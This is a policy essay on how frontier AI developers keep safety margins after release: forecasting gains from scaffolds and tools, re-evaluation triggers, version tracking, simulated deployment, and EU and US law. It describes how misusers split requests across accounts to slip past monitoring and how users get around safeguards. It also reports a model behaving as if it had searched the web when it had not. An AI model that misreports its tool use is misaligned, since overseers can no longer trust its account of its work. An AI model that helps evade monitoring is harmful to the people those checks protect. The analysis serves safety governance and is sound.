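Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.0 in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage, apparently from Google DeepMind, saying that the company may test more often or change its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. This is a sensible way to keep a margin up to date, but the passage gives no size for the buffer and no maximum interval between tests, and "may" leaves the decision to the company. The assessors gave the framework 25% for how it accounts for the effect of enhancements after training on capability tests. They asked which enhancements the company had assumed and what it had forecast, and noted that reasoning models can gain a lot from extra computing after training.

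### Whether forecasts can support a release

A safety margin depends on a forecast of how much ability a model will gain after release, and a developer that sets no margin is in effect forecasting no gain. That forecast is hard to defend for a product with a search tool. Even a rough estimate gives the developer a reason to strengthen safeguards early or plan the next test.

Eli and Joel, working with the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly enhancements improve by extending Davidson and colleagues' analysis over time. They wanted to inform decisions about open models and stolen weights, where a developer can't stop others from adding tools. They produced "very rough estimates" and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for direct tests on dangerous capabilities instead of an average across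 tasks.

Goemans and colleagues are most hopeful about forecasting gains from extra computing per task, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing and performance. Testers can also measure much of this gain in advance by running the model at 10 or 100 times its normal budget. If prices later fall, more users will be able to afford a level of performance that testers have already seen. Goemans and colleagues consider gains from scaffolds harder to extrapolate, and testers can't measure in advance the gain from a scaffold that nobody has designed.

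They also acknowledge that developers can't yet easily base safety decisions on forecasts. In the worked example, the developer can release the model if it assumes an eightfold gain but not if it assumes a sixteenfold gain, and both are within the range that Epoch AI calls typical. A developer that wants to release the model can choose the lower figure and cite published evidence for it. The first reasoning models show that a method can also fail when progress changes direction, which is when a margin matters most.

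Forecasts are therefore more useful for justifying caution than for justifying release. A developer could publish a range of plausible gains before testing and accept an inability argument only if the model would stay below the threshold even with the largest gain in that range. If any gain in the range would take the model over the threshold, the developer should treat the margin as gone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how elicitation would improve and how the model would score at the next round of tests. If companies published such forecasts and later compared them with the results, they would gradually learn how large their errors tend to be.

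### When no margin is left

A developer without a margin can still release a model, but it has to argue that safeguards will prevent serious harm even if the model is capable of it, instead of showing that the model is below the threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it might be unable to show that a model was close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk.

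Anthropic had reached roughly this position by February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but found that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, so that its case didn't depend only on what the model couldn't do.

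OpenAI made the change for Astra in cybersecurity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, describes preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model did and that the company would need stronger safeguards to release it. Constantin reports that one of these safeguards, new monitoring, adds about 20% to the company's computing needs.

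Safeguards can include filters that block dangerous requests, access restricted to trusted users, and security against theft of the weights. Testers have to find out whether a determined user can get around these safeguards, which new tools may also make easier. The developer still needs a margin below the next threshold. For example, OpenAI applies High safeguards to Astra in biology, but for the Critical level it relies on an argument that the model lacks the capability.

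This option is largely unavailable for a model with public weights, since users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 policy that such a model may be unable to pass a test of resistance to misuse. A developer that has neither a margin nor adequate safeguards can keep the weights private, limit access or delay the release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

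## Monitoring released systems and deciding when to test again

A safety margin holds only while gains after release stay smaller than the developer assumed. The ten months in the worked example could turn out to be three or thirty, so the developer has to monitor the released system and test it again when something important changes. A re-evaluation trigger is an event or date, set in advance, that requires the developer to test again.

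### Recording which system the testers examined

A later score means little unless testers know what produced the earlier one. Their record should cover all four parts of P(W, S, R, B):

- an identifier for the weights that can't later point to a different model
- the versions of the scaffold, tools and filters, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model)
- the test date and a saved copy of every page the model opened
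- the tokens, time and attempts that the model had for each task.

Testers should also note why the model failed each task. If it failed because nobody had published a certain manual, the people who watch the web after release will know to look for that manual.

Outsiders can rarely match a published score to the system they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, examined the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies). None documented everything needed to make that match: a versioned name for the evaluated model, a version identifier that users can see, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims. The researchers also probed deployed systems, in one case for 30 days, and found that behaviour could vary with time, language and host. Without a documented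 version, they couldn't tell what had caused the differences.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 uses names such as "gpt-5-thinking", but customers request dated versions, and no public information links the two. DeepSeek kept one model name in service for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

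Anthropic came closest, because it named the exact version it had evaluated. However, some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model could cross a threshold, but the scores don't describe the released version. Anthropic could solve this by also publishing the released version's scores.

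These findings come from public documents, so the companies may still have good internal records. A public link is technically possible, because the host Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. Outsiders can't easily detect a swapped model themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that statistical tests on a model's output need many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

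Developers can overlook changes too. According to the blog post *Silent Quantization* (tianpan.co, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in April that three changes had made Claude Code's output worse for weeks before the company traced and reversed them. Users complain when a product gets worse, but they have much less reason to report that it has become better at something dangerous.

### Watching for changes

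Different people can see different changes, so a monitoring plan should say who watches for each one.

| Trigger | Who can see it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a new tool, a connector or a higher computing limit | The developer | Full test before launch |
| The developer changes the system prompt, filters or search system | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes a log | Small fixed set of tests |
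| An agent's memory passes a set size or age | Whoever stores the memory | Small fixed set, with a copy or imitation of the memory |
| Someone publishes a scaffold that clearly beats the previous best | Anyone | Small fixed set in that scaffold |
| Someone builds a better scaffold and keeps it private | Its builder, and perhaps the developer through unusual traffic | Small fixed set in the closest imitation testers can build |
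| Material appears that the model lacked in a failed task | Anyone who knows why the model failed | Rerun of the affected tasks |
| Prices fall enough to multiply what an attacker can afford | Anyone | Small fixed set with a larger budget |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | The victim, the developer or a government | Full test |
| A date set at release arrives | Everyone, if the developer published it | Full test |

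The fixed date matters because nobody may notice a private scaffold. Company frameworks have mostly used intervals of three to six months.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a simpler scheme with three triggers. If the developer changed a component, such as the search system or a tool, it would have to disclose the change within a set time. A measurable shift in behaviour across a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A large enough shift in capability would require a full new evaluation. The component trigger is the most practical, because the developer always knows when it has changed a component. The capability trigger is partly circular, since someone has to run a test to learn that the capability has shifted, so it needs a smaller, regular test to set it off.

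Goemans and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper on non-model gains that developers track changes outside the company by watching public leaderboards for AI agents, GitHub, research papers and social media. This would probably have caught the Naptime scaffold, whose makers published their results, but it would have missed the scaffold used in the Chinese cyber-espionage campaign, which the attackers did not publish.

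Watching public sites also produces many false alarms, because most new scaffold releases add little and scores vary by chance. On Cybench, one of the leaderboards that Goemans and colleagues name, a new record may also reflect copied solutions. A leaderboard result is a good reason to try a scaffold on private tasks, but poor evidence that a dangerous capability has increased. Developers could spend time on a new method only if it beats the previous best by a set minimum, such as 10 points.

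Goemans and colleagues also want developers to share threat intelligence, meaning information about how attackers use AI. Sharing could reveal private scaffolds and expose an attacker who divides the work among several companies' models. But the information exists only after someone has noticed an attack, so sharing it can limit repeated misuse better than it can prevent the first case. Companies may also hesitate to tell competitors or the public that criminals have used their products successfully.

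Goemans and colleagues argue that companies building products on other companies' models should take some responsibility for evaluating any product, such as a coding assistant, that is much more capable than the model inside it. The product's maker knows the scaffold and controls when it changes, while the model's developer often does neither. Goemans and colleagues accept that it would be hard to pick out the few important products among so many.

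A small software company would also find the proposal difficult to carry out. It is unlikely to have private biology tests or a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and it may not even know when the underlying model changes. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study also had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. The company could instead report any large gain on an agreed set of harmless tasks and leave the dangerous-capability tests to the model's developer. This would still miss people who publish a scaffold as free code and have no company behind them.

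### Running a small set of tests regularly

A small fixed set might contain 50 private tasks and take a day to run. It should include tasks that the model narrowly failed at release, because it is likely to pass those first. Testers should run each task several times at release. If they chose tasks based on a single failed attempt, the model would pass some the next time by luck and would seem to have improved.

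Repeating the tests in the original scaffold can't detect gains from new tools. Testers therefore need to run two versions of the tests, one in the original set-up with the saved documents, and one with the best available scaffold, current web access and a budget that an attacker could now afford.

| Score in the original set-up | Score in the best current set-up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
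| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of capability drift on these tasks |
| Unchanged | Higher | New tools, material or budget, or leaked answers |
| Higher | Higher | A change to the weights or to how the developer serves the model |
| Lower | Any | More refusals, a fault, or a weaker version of the model |

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. The fresh set guards against a developer tuning the system to the permanent one. The framework also offers a simple measure of change between versions t and t + 1:

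D = the share of requests for which the two versions produce different types of outcome

An outcome type might be an answer, a refusal or a request for human help. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 200 requests both before and after an update, but it now answers ten that it used to refuse and refuses ten that it used to answer. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but the outcome type has changed for 20 requests, so D is 10% and testers can inspect those 20. D misses an answer that changes from wrong to right, because both count as answers. This change matters most for a dangerous capability, so testers also have to score whether each answer is correct, as *RADE* advises.

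Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise when nothing has changed, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. A developer that ran a full evaluation after every alarm would waste much effort and might start to ignore alarms. Rerunning the small set before a full evaluation would take a day and reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to under 1%.

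### Testing in full and acting on the result

When a trigger requires a full test, the developer should repeat the whole evaluation with current methods, including new elicitation. It should also run some of the original tasks in their original conditions, so that testers can distinguish changes in the model from changes in the test.

An update to the weights calls for the most caution. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gives a proof that tests of a model's visible responses can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. The proof is about alignment, but there is no good reason to assume that a capability result is more likely to remain valid after an update.

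A developer that plans to add a tool can test the model with it before launching it. But when an outsider publishes a scaffold, people can use it at once, and the full test may take weeks. The developer should therefore decide before releasing the model what it will do during such a test, such as lowering the computing limit per user or restricting the riskiest kinds of request.

If the model is over the threshold, the developer has to add the required safeguards or withdraw it. Switching off the tool that caused the gain may be enough in the developer's own product, but it is less effective when customers use the model through an API, because they can connect their own search engine.

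Withdrawal can also be slow when other companies host the model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but that Amazon's cloud service listed the model for another 143 days. The model was old and its retirement was not an emergency, so a host might well act faster if a developer reported a danger. A developer that relies on withdrawing a model should put a removal deadline in the hosting contract.

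### Testing the path of a system that learns

Agents with memory complicate this plan because a million users may soon each have a slightly different system. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that evaluators should study how such a system changes over time instead of testing only the released version. Their argument covers systems that learn within one conversation, systems that store notes or skills between conversations, and systems whose weights change.

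One proposal is to run many copies of the system in a sandbox, through long series of simulated interactions, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals, testers pause each copy's learning, measure what it can do, and then resume it. The pause keeps the system from learning from the tests, a problem Barez raised in work for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Testers could then use the records of how each copy developed to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will develop.

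Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that such predictions will always work. A learning system may be chaotic, so that two copies with almost identical histories end up very different. It may also have several stable end states, in which case every path in the sandbox could lead to a harmless one while some rare sequence of requests leads to a different one. A single example would prove that either problem exists, but testing more paths without finding one can't rule it out.

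A sandbox can miss dangerous abilities even without chaos. If a share q of real histories leads to a dangerous level of ability, and the sandbox samples N histories at random, the chance that it misses all the dangerous ones is (1 − q)^N. For q = 1% and N = 50, that chance is about 61%. Testers would need about 300 histories to bring it below 5%. Yet 1% of a million users is 10,000 people, and an attacker wouldn't choose a history at random.

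Nobody yet knows how serious these problems are for real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test this, starting with today's memory features. They also suggest limiting the problem by design, for example by capping how much experience a system can accumulate and by pausing or reversing learning when predictions fail. Barez suggests setting a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state before it is evaluated again, logging what it has learned, and putting an expiry date on every evaluation report.

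A cap on memory seems the most useful of these for capability thresholds. If an agent's notes can never exceed a certain length, testers can fill that space with the most helpful notes experts can write and measure the result. Few agents are likely to collect better notes on their own, so testers don't have to predict which notes a user's agent will collect.

### What simulated deployment can predict

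OpenAI has tested another way to learn about a system before people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and kept everything up to one of the user's messages. They had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

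In 13 cases, a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. When the researchers included every kind of misbehaviour they tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may fix.

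The method measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a determined person could get from the model, even if nobody has tried yet. Ordinary conversations contain few serious attempts to build a weapon, and a model's answers to unrelated questions would not reveal whether it could help with one. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

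Old conversations are also a poor guide to new tools, because the users who wrote them didn't have those tools. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can access. Simulated deployment therefore can't replace a capability test after a product gains search or memory.

One of their findings does support regular testing. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between models. Changes in the system prompt and in what users asked for may explain part of this. Either way, a measurement from release day would have gone out of date even without a new model.

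### What the law requires after release

The most detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

According to the Future of Life Institute, elicitation under the code must match the abilities of likely misusers, be at least state of the art, and fit the model's expected use. A developer whose product will search the web would struggle to meet that standard with closed-book tests alone. The chapter also requires a safety margin that accounts for capability gains after the assessment.

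After release, a developer must keep gathering information about what the model can do, including in its own products. The chapter's examples include public leaderboards, rewards for reporting flaws, and watching software sites and forums. The developer must also run lighter tests at trigger points it has defined in advance, for example by time, computing power used per task or access to tools. It must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay their publications by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

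The developer must describe in a report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, or the argument becomes materially weaker for some other reason, the developer must carry out a full new assessment and update the report. The chapter's examples of triggers include new tools, more computing per task, new integrations, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the trigger is a change the developer makes itself, it must finish the assessment before launching the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months.

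If a developer judges that the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules cover most of the plan described above, but they leave gaps. For changes from outside, the update is due within a "reasonable" time, with no fixed deadline. Developers can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities and access to tools haven't changed, but a developer that hasn't tested the model recently may not know whether they have. The examples don't include new material on the web, though it would count if it made the earlier assessment materially inaccurate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the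 Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) criticises current laws for basing their thresholds on the computing used to train a model and ignoring the computing used to run it. This is a fair criticism of how the EU decides which models to presume risky, but less so of the duties, since under the code, extra computing per task is a ground for a new assessment. The gap mainly affects smaller models that become dangerous in a good scaffold, because they may never come under the rules.

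California's law requires less testing after release. Its effective date is 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A developer must publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (California Legislature, *SB 53*). Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). They must also review their safety frameworks every year (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*) and tell the state every three months about risks from their own internal use of models.

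The law largely leaves developers to decide when a model counts as substantially modified. A company could argue that a new search tool or agent product changes the system, not the model. Goodwin also reports that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information. That exclusion makes sense for a model that repeats a web page, but its effect is less clear when a model combines twenty public pages into a plan that none of them contains.

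New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar measure, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The governor's office said the act requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident report can prompt a new test, but only after something has gone wrong.

The US federal framework centres on access before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. Early access could improve the first test, but it doesn't help with a scaffold that someone writes six months later. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the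 framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it also provides for later tests.

### Where monitoring fails

A developer can learn a lot from its users' conversations, but reading them intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Goemans and colleagues discuss cloud companies using automated systems that would keep records only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

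Even a good filter would produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a month, 100 of them serious attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 real alarms and about a million false ones. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, for example by inspecting records only when suspicious content coincides with unusually heavy use of computing power. They are unsure whether dangerous work will keep needing enough computing power to stand out, now that ordinary agents also run for hours.

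An attacker can also divide a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless, and spread them over several accounts or companies. To detect this, a developer would have to link conversations over months, which intrudes further on privacy, and it still couldn't see requests sent to a competitor. Monitoring traffic is therefore a weak way to detect that a capability has increased, and developers shouldn't treat a month without suspicious requests as evidence that it hasn't.

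Other companies' systems are even harder to observe. A customer may keep its scaffold, memory and documents on its own computers and send the model only short requests. Hosting companies add their own filters and sometimes compress models to save money. Ferrara (2026) objects in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that compressed versions inherit the full model's evaluation and that people rarely check them again. Only one of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study disclosed how it had compressed each model.

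Monitoring is most limited for models with public weights, because people can run them privately, where the developer can't see the traffic. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI while it runs and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

Testing an open model again is still worthwhile. Testers can use a bad result to warn the people who would have to defend against an attack, such as software maintainers or companies that make DNA to order, and developers can use it when deciding what to do about the next model. But developers can't undo the release, so a rule requiring them to recall a dangerous model has little effect.

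A developer can do some of this monitoring before it publishes the weights. The EU code lists delayed publication as an example of a safety measure. The developer could offer the model only through its own servers for six months, run the small set of tests each month, and publish the weights only if the best current score stayed well below the threshold. Hosted use would not reveal gains from retraining, so testers would have to retrain the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Scaffolds and documents would keep improving after publication, so the margin at publication would have to cover those later gains for as long as people kept using the model.
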